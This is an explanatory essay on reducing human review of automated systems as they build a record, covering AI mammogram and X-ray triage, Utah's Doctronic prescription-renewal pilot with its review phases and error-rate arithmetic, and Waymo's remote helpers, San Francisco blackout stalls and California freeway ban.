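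In the trial behind that decision, Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested the system at ten primary care sites. It detected 87% of patients with more than mild retinopathy and cleared 91% of those without it. Missing about one affected patient in eight would be a poor result for a specialist, but many people with diabetes don't have regular eye examinations. Without the system, nobody may check their eyes at all. The rule covers this case because *p*(person) is high when no person is available.

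Other systems clear normal chest X-rays. The Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification in 2022 for ChestLink, which writes the reports for X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to radiologists. Louis Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested it on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. It would have cleared 28% of the normal X-rays, which was only 8% of the total because most of the patients had abnormal ones. It would have sent 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays to radiologists, whose original reports had identified only 72% of them as abnormal.

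Even so, about ten of the roughly 130 X-rays that ChestLink would have cleared were abnormal. If a system wrongly passes a normal X-ray to a radiologist, the radiologist can correct the mistake, but nobody rechecks an abnormal one that the system clears. A hospital therefore has to set the threshold for clearing X-rays much more cautiously than the threshold for passing them on.

MASAI's threshold would be far too loose for letting the AI clear scans alone. On the Norwegian scans, the version of Transpara used in the trial gave a score of 9 or lower to about one in eight of the cancers that radiologists had found. If the AI had cleared every scan with such a score, the programme would have missed these cancers at that screening. A threshold for clearing scans would have to be much lower, so it would save less work.

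*Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* (Wang, 2026) estimates what might happen if AI read every mammogram alone. It models 10,000 women and measures benefits in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health.

| Who reads the scans | Cost | QALYs gained over two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | $19.18 million | – |
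| One radiologist and AI | $18.86 million | 15.9 |
| AI alone | $20.53 million | 72.0 |

AI alone produces the largest health gain but also more false alarms and higher costs. Moving from one radiologist with AI to AI alone costs about $30,000 for each additional QALY, well below the study's $50,000 threshold. Wang nevertheless recommends introducing AI in phases while radiologists stay involved. That seems wise, because the results depend most on the AI's specificity, the share of healthy women it correctly clears, and a screening programme can measure this while radiologists are still reading every scan.

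## Prescription renewals in Utah: withdrawing review in stages

In the Swedish trial, a radiologist read every scan, however low the AI's risk score. Utah has approved a plan for physicians to check less of an AI system's work as it builds a good record. The system belongs to Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health assistant and sells video visits with doctors. Since January 2026, the system has handled Utah residents' requests to renew prescriptions, a task normally reserved for licensed professionals.

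Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. If the agency that regulates a field agrees, the office can temporarily relax state rules for one company to learn whether the rules need changing. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic. All the parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title.

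The AI may renew a prescription that a licensed provider has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a treatment, change a dose, or renew controlled substances or injectables. The task is still fairly wide. The original list of permitted drugs had 192 entries, including antidepressants, contraceptives, diabetes tablets and blood thinners.

Doctronic supported its application with a study, co-written by its founders, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care consultations. But the study tested a different task from renewing prescriptions. Urgent care usually involves a new problem, whereas a renewal depends on whether an existing treatment still suits the patient.

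### From request to pharmacy

Suppose a patient is running out of apixaban, a blood thinner. She creates an account, and an outside company verifies her identity. She then photographs the bottle or an old label, and the AI reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches hers. If it can't, the process stops and she gets an email address for technical support.

Doctronic next looks her up in Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, her case goes to a physician licensed in Utah. Otherwise, the AI asks why she takes apixaban and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, her other medicines, recent changes in her health and any laboratory tests she should have had. It compares her answers with clinical guidelines, then approves the renewal or escalates the case.

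The pharmacist can see that an approved renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. The patient can also ask for a physician at any point. Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that each renewal cost $4 and that patients whose requests the AI did not clear could have a free video visit.

Some reasons for escalation are specific, such as a conflicting dose, but others are vague. The agreement refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" for clinical complexity but doesn't list them. Legion Health's separate renewal pilot in Utah has clearer limits. Its AI must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidality, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

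### The three phases

Schedule B of the agreement sets out how physicians' review would decrease.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

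Press accounts disagree about the first number. Medical Economics reported that physicians would review 250 decisions in each drug class, but the signed agreement required only 250 patients in total. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since changed the requirement. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now becomes eligible for phase two separately, after 250 filled prescriptions in that group, and the office still has to approve the move.

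The sources also conflict over phase two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will check a 10% sample, but under Schedule B, physicians must review every decision in phase two, and sampling begins only in phase three.

Like a job coach's fading, this plan ties the withdrawal of support to performance on the actual task. But Schedule B lists measures of performance, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, without setting a pass mark for any of them. It also sets no deadline for the reviews in phase two, which matters because a renewal may last only 30 days. The office can change or end the pilot at any time, but Schedule B has no rule for returning to full review if the AI's performance gets worse.

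A physician's name will stay on every prescription, even in phase three, but this is less of a safeguard than it appears. Although the office describes the licensing standards for responsible clinicians as "untouched", the agreement waives enforcement of several of them against a physician who is only the named prescriber and never deals with the patient. Patients can still sue, but a physician who contributes only a name has even less to do than Uber's operator did and can't catch the system's mistakes.

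### The first five months

The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. The table applies the percentages that Fierce Healthcare reported to 1,000 requests.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **720** |
| First physician agreed | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, but second agreed with the AI | 43 |
| Neither physician agreed | 22 |
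| **AI escalated the case** | **280** |
| Physician agreed | 193 |
| Physician thought the AI was too cautious | 87 |

The first physician therefore agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of the two agreed with 97%. The lower figure is the better guide because a second physician looked at a case only if the first had doubts, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. If second physicians had also checked the other 655 cases, they would probably have questioned some of them.

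The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem and the AI didn't uncover it, a physician could easily agree with the AI and be wrong for the same reason. The same problem weakens a comparison in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, which report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That would be a good standard if the physicians had questioned the patients themselves. The slides also report that an independent evaluation has begun.

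In the 22 cases in which neither physician agreed, the usual objection was that the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, so these cases were not necessarily dangerous. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and its clinicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. These ratings are more informative than the lack of incidents, because physicians checked every renewal before it reached a patient. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

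Unnecessary escalations take up physicians' time and make patients wait. If Doctronic eliminated all 87, the AI would approve about 81% of requests instead of 72%. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. But TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes state officials who call overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

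Officials have good reason to be patient, because a system tuned to approve more appropriate renewals may also approve more inappropriate ones. The office intends its agreements not to reward companies for escalating fewer cases, but a company that charges $4 for a renewal and nothing for a video visit presumably saves money when the AI does so.

### What 250 reviews can show

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious errors. If the AI's true rate of serious errors is *p*, and errors are independent, the chance of this happening is

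(1 − *p*)^250.

This probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%. So 250 clean reviews rule out rates above about 1.2% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. Dividing three by the number of reviews gives a quick approximation of this limit.

| Reviews with no serious error | Highest true error rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

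Whether 1.2% is low enough depends on how many renewals the AI will handle and how often physicians make the same mistakes. At 10,000 renewals a year, it would mean 120 serious errors. If physicians make a serious error in one renewal in 1,000, an AI that made them five times as often would still have a 29% chance of getting through 250 reviews without one. The pilot has no comparison group of ordinary renewals, so the physicians' actual rate is unknown.

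Counting reviews by group makes a big difference for the less common drugs. Only five of the original 192 drugs were blood thinners or similar medicines. If patients requested every drug equally often, 250 reviews across the whole list would include six or seven from this class. Even if seven reviews found no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 35%. With 250 clean reviews for the class, the upper limit falls to 1.2%, the same as for any other class.

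If the office now groups drugs by the nine classes on the list, phase one will require 2,250 reviews instead of 250. That seems a clear improvement, because an AI that renews statins well may not do the same for blood thinners. But a class can be too broad. The cardiovascular class has about 40 drugs, and common ones such as statins could make up most of its 250 reviews.

The true limit could be higher than 1.2%. If the reviewing physicians notice only half of the serious errors, the limit doubles to 2.4%. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many people return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. The 250 prescriptions may therefore come from far fewer than 250 patients, and an error in one person's medical history could affect all of that person's renewals.

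The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. Schedule B allows regular updates to the AI but doesn't restart the count after an update. TechTarget reported that Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. She is also on the state's healthcare AI advisory group.

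Phase two would add much more evidence. If physicians found no serious errors in 1,250 reviews across the first two phases, the limit would fall to 0.24%. The monthly samples in phase three provide weaker evidence. If the AI handles 1,000 renewals a month and makes ten serious errors, a 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including any of them, and a 10% sample about 65%. Doctronic could catch more errors with the same effort by sampling the riskier drugs more heavily.

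### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned about the pilot only after it had started. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, because the dose may need adjusting or a new drug may interact with the old one. Patients who keep renewing without reassessment may spend months or years on a treatment that no longer suits them.

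Other organizations shared these concerns. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, rejected the idea that renewal is a low-risk administrative task. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the Board to press for strong safeguards.

State officials replied the next day and refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the Board's role is advisory. The first point is a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, but it doesn't address the later phases, when the AI will send renewals without a physician's approval.

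The dispute was also about who should decide what the AI may do. Doctronic proposed the list of drugs, outside clinicians recommended removing some, and the two state agencies approved the result. In ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Alan Smith, the Board's chair, summarized the state's message to his colleagues as "No, you don't have a say in it." A job developer would normally talk to the people who already do the work before changing who does it.

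Consulting the Board earlier would probably have improved the list. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly criticized some of the drugs on it, the office removed flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. It has also removed a headache medicine containing butalbital. The Board now has a working group that meets regularly with the office and comments on new proposals.

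Physicians may also use renewals for purposes that aren't on any task list. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that physicians use an expiring prescription as a reason to bring patients in and check for other problems. With Doctronic, the original prescriber may not know about the renewal. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the company updates Surescripts but leaves it to patients to tell their doctors. Doctronic does limit how many times a patient can renew a drug without seeing a clinician, which should preserve some of these visits.

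The Food and Drug Administration may also have authority over the system, because the agency regulates AI that directly affects medical decisions and Utah can waive only its own rules. Doctronic's executives consider their system part of medical practice, which states regulate, and would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the agency's permission.

### The missing health record

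Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received. It doesn't reliably show laboratory results, blood pressure readings or new diagnoses, which are in the records of the patient's own doctor. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain these records.

The office considered three options. It could require either the records or a free telehealth appointment before any renewal. It could require Doctronic to recommend these steps but let patients decline and give a reason. Or it could leave the rules alone. It chose the second, partly because it expected a strict requirement to add only a little safety and partly because it wanted data from the pilot, including patients' reasons for declining. It also noted that a strict requirement would restrict access for people without a regular doctor. By one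 estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

The office also argued that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. Clinicians may approve them in batches with little individual review, and a Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's own records. This is a fair objection to comparing the AI with an ideal doctor. But the office concedes that pharmacists talk to patients in person and may remember them, and that full records matter most in treating chronic disease, which Doctronic's renewals are meant to treat.

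Two of its other arguments are weaker. The first, that physicians already review every renewal, is true only in phase one. The second is that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the same memorandum recommends requiring laboratory results for apixaban, two other drugs that prevent clots, and the diuretic chlorthalidone, all of which were on the list.

Those recommendations may do more for safety than the general rule on records. The AI would have to ask the patient taking apixaban about bleeding, new painkillers and planned surgery, and refer her to a physician if she answered "yes" to any of these. Her first renewal would last 30 days. She would need to see a physician after about 90 days, and a physician would then have to review her treatment twice a year. Long-term users of prednisone, a steroid, would need a visit at 60 days and then every three months.

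The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which denied any liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed exempting renewals in the pilot from both terms. Its agreements now require companies to carry insurance against harm from the AI or cover the cost themselves.

### The pilot's current phase and the October expansion

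Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic was still in phase one after seven months, although the company told the Associated Press in July that it expected to fully automate renewals soon. The agreement's 12-month term ended in October 2026. It is unclear whether the office has extended it or allowed any group of drugs to enter phase two. All the published results therefore come from an AI system under full review, and there is no evidence yet about what happens when that review is withdrawn.

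The state has expanded its program anyway. In October, it announced new healthcare pilots and outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026). One pilot goes further than Doctronic's by letting an AI system start a treatment. Nolla Health's system can prescribe creams and other topical treatments to adults whose acne is not severe (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). It chooses from a list of approved treatments, based on the patient's answers to questions and photographs of their face.

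Physicians will approve Nolla's prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, they will review the prescriptions at the end of each day, and after that they will check a weekly sample. The daily deadline is an improvement on Doctronic's agreement. Two other pilots, one for renewals and one for pelvic floor therapy, had not begun by early October.

If the first 100 prescriptions contain no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3%. That may be acceptable for an acne cream, since most mistakes would be easy to reverse. The more harm a mistake could do, the stronger the case for sending the decision to a person, and for doing more reviews before removing that person. The office says it requires more evidence where the risk is greater. But Doctronic's rule requires the same 250 prescriptions for every group, whether the drugs in it are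 mostly vitamins and stomach remedies or blood thinners.

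## Waymo: limits on where a driverless car may go

Utah limits Doctronic's AI mainly by listing the drugs it may renew, whereas the limits on a driverless car are about places and conditions. The car's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which its makers designed it to operate. This domain is a task boundary. The car drives within it with nobody on board to take over, and shouldn't drive itself beyond it.

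Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas. Two of its failures happened inside the domain California had approved. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left its cars waiting at dark traffic signals, and in November 2026, three of its cars drove into a closed section of freeway.

### How the domain grows and shrinks

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves each company's domain, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates the paid rides. Under rules the DMV adopted in April 2026, a company must test its cars with a safety driver and then without one before applying to offer a service. Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that light vehicles must cover 50,000 miles at each stage of testing. These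 stages resemble the phases in Utah, although mileage alone measures how much the cars have driven, not how well.

A company that already has a permit expands by asking the DMV to approve new roads or conditions. Until November 2025, Waymo could operate in Northern California only on the San Francisco Peninsula and in San Jose, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The DMV then approved a larger area. The CPUC may also have to approve new passenger safety plans. Waymo requested this approval in *Advice Letter 0002* (2024), eight days after an earlier expansion.

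Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, after driving on California's freeways for years (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Two months later, the CPUC asked whether a company that adds a new type of road, such as freeways, should have to attest again to its experience on the road. Waymo (2026) replied that established companies shouldn't have to do so for "expansions and other incremental modifications". Freeways turned out to be more than an incremental change, though the requirement probably wouldn't have prevented the later trouble, since Waymo already had the experience.

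A domain can also shrink at short notice. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, the April rules let emergency officials electronically tell a company to move its cars out of an area, or keep them away from it, within two minutes.

### What the car should do at the edge

No map covers everything a car might meet, so designers also have to plan for situations the software can't handle. In those situations, the car should reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, such as being parked out of traffic. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that this term needs a minimum standard. He thinks a car that stops to wait for help in a lane where a human driver wouldn't stop arguably belongs in a lower category of automation, one that still depends on a person being ready to take over.

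If one of Aurora's driverless trucks asks for help and gets no answer, it should do something safe by itself, such as pulling off the freeway, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Waymo's cars can likewise find a place to pull over if they lose contact with Waymo. But in San Francisco the cars were still in contact and the answers were late, so some of them waited at the junction.

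### The remote helpers

Waymo's cars can request help from remote workers, who respond but do not drive the cars. Ryan McNamara (2026), Waymo's head of operations, described their work in a letter to Senator Edward Markey. Some requests are simple, such as checking whether a car is clean, while others involve suggesting a path around an obstacle. An exchange usually takes seconds, and the worker then moves on to another car. The software can reject the advice, and it resolves most requests before anyone responds.

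A more experienced team in the US deals with collisions and the police. It also has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 Waymo had used the tool only in training.

This job avoids the main problem in the Tempe crash, because nobody has to watch an uneventful drive for hours. But helpers depend on the software to detect when it needs them, and the software doesn't catch all bad advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a helper gave it incorrect information.

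In February 2026, about 70 helpers were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one helper for every 43 cars, or somewhat fewer cars when part of the fleet is parked. About half of the helpers work in the Philippines. Markey's office objects that these helpers don't need a US driving licence and that signals take longer to reach them, typically 250 milliseconds instead of 150. The licence objection seems stronger, because the helpers don't steer the cars and so an extra tenth of a second matters little.

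All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their helpers intervene. Waymo considers this rate a trade secret. Without it, outsiders can't judge whether 70 helpers are enough, even on an ordinary day.

### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a helper to confirm that it is safe to cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced this check early in its deployment and had not yet adapted it to a much larger fleet.

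According to Waymo's filing to the CPUC, some signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level and helpers took longer to answer. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 pm and hurried to park its cars or bring them back to its depots.

Between noon and 11 pm, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. Waymo had 829 cars there during those hours, so each made about two stops on average. Some accounts mistakenly describe the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Some stops had other causes, such as congestion. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it.

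The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. Even if every long stop had happened at one of these, there would have been only about one long stop for every four or five crossings. Most crossings went well, but the failures came close together in time and place. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), at least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

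The power cut also overwhelmed Waymo's telephone line for emergency services. One of the city's dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Since July 2026, a state law has required companies to connect emergency workers to a person within 30 seconds.

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems mostly right, since it is reasonable for one car to ask for confirmation at a dark signal, and this becomes a problem only when hundreds do it at once.

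### How many helpers are enough?

Suppose a company has 800 cars in a city. Each car needs a helper's answer once an hour on average, and each answer takes 45 seconds. That is 600 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep 10 helpers busy. The company employs 20, one for every 40 cars. If the requests are independent, a standard queueing formula shows that fewer than one request in 200 has to wait.

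Then the power fails, and every car needs an answer after about 10 minutes of driving. Twenty helpers can give about 27 answers a minute, but the cars initially send 80 requests a minute. A queue forms, and it stops growing only because waiting cars don't send new requests. Once it settles, each car gets an answer every

800 / 26.7 = 30 minutes.

Each car drives for 10 of every 30 minutes and is stopped for the rest, so two-thirds of the fleet is stationary at any moment. Ten minutes into the power cut, about 340 cars have already stopped.

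| Company's response | Cars stopped at any moment |
|---|---|
| Keep 20 helpers | 533 of 800 |
| Double to 40 helpers | 267 of 800 |
| Triple to 60 helpers | About 60 of 800 |
| Keep 20 helpers, but change the software so that each car needs help only every 40 minutes | About 15 of 800 |
| Keep 20 helpers, but park 600 cars | About 14 of the other 200 |

Changing the software or parking cars works better than doubling the staff, and costs less than paying 40 extra helpers to wait for a rare emergency. Waymo can now do something similar by marking a region as having a blackout, which reduces the number of requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an alert. The company says it has improved its staffing for major incidents, but its representatives couldn't give San Francisco's supervisors any numbers.

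A larger fleet can make the problem worse. When requests are independent, the random variation in demand grows only with the square root of the average, so a company with four times as many cars would need about 60 helpers, not 80, to keep the same safety margin. But if one event affected all 3,200 cars, 60 helpers would leave three-quarters of them stopped. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, call for additional permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size, which this arithmetic supports.

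The rates in this example are invented, because Waymo keeps the real ones secret. The example is too pessimistic about staffing, since helpers who normally serve other cities can assist cars in San Francisco, but too optimistic about traffic, since it ignores the congestion that stopped cars cause. Smith points out that some of Waymo's cars were blocking others, so helpers may have to free them in a particular order.

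Waymo's fix is also specific to power cuts. An earthquake might damage roads and mobile networks as well as traffic signals, and a car with information about the blackout would still need help with the other damage.

### One mistake, many cars

Human drivers can also hesitate at a dark traffic light, but they don't all react the same way or wait for the same office to answer. Waymo's cars share their software and helpers, so a weakness in either can affect hundreds of cars at once, whereas if Carmen misreads an appliance label, the mistake affects one audit.

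The freeway incidents suggest the same problem on a smaller scale. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. If one car misreads the cones and signs, others with the same software probably will too. If each car instead had an independent 1% chance of misreading a closure, all three would misread the same one only one time in a million.

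Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the next day a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. An officer had to swerve in front of it.

Waymo had already tried to fix how its cars handle closures. In May, its cars drove into freeway construction zones, and the company paused freeway rides. It filed a recall report in June describing more than a dozen such incidents, and resumed the rides later in the year. The fix evidently wasn't enough, though shared software should make repairs easier because one update can correct every car.

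The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November, six days after the incident on Route 101 near Burlingame. A spokesperson told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The ban covers passenger service and driverless testing, but Waymo can still test on freeways with a specialist in the car. Waymo replied that the incident involved no collisions or injuries.

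The DMV's order applies only in California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. This was sensible because a car in Phoenix could make the same mistake.

Banning the cars from every freeway keeps them out of construction closures, but Waymo also loses all the ordinary freeway driving its cars may do well. A more precise limit would exclude only the closures, but these move from night to night, and the software can't apply the limit when it fails to recognize a closure. The consultants had the same difficulty with the brand case. A ban on all freeways avoids this problem because freeways are easy to identify on a map.

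Remote helpers are a weak safeguard against this kind of mistake, because nothing prompts a request for help when the software mistakes a closed road for an open one. It is unclear whether the three cars requested help.

### The safety record

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) contrasts the freeway ban with Waymo's claim that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The figure covers 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo compares the number of crashes involving its cars with an estimate for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

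Waymo says its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). If that is an 82% reduction, human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes and Waymo's cars had about 185. The table converts these counts to rates and adds the results of a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent group funded by insurers, as reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*.

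| Study | Miles driven by Waymo | Waymo's crashes per million miles | Human drivers' crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, injury crashes | 271 million | 0.68 | 3.8 | −82% |
| IIHS | About 50 million | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The estimate for human drivers is the weakest part of such comparisons, because it has to account for the kinds of streets the cars drive on and for unreported minor crashes. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, adds that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Still, the estimate would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. If people had only half as many injury crashes as Waymo assumes, its cars would still have about 64% fewer than human drivers.

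Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers varies a lot between cities. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the IIHS found Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as an exception to the overall result. The national average therefore depends partly on where Waymo drives most, and a good record in Phoenix is limited evidence about a new city. The figures are also weak evidence about deaths, because at the US average of a little over one road death per 100 million miles, only about three would be expected over Waymo's 271 million miles.

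There is still strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers, and it doesn't conflict with the DMV's decision. Neither failure would count against Waymo in these studies, because a delayed ambulance isn't a crash and the cars on Route 101 didn't hit anyone. Freeway rides also probably account for few of the 271 million miles, because by the end of June they had been available for less than eight months, with a pause in that time.

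Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. A useful measure would be the share of active closures the cars enter, out of all those they encounter. If they encountered 1,000 and entered none, the true share could still be as high as 0.3%, by the same calculation as for Utah's prescriptions. The closures would also have to be different ones, because a thousand cars with the same software passing the same row of cones would provide little more evidence than one car.
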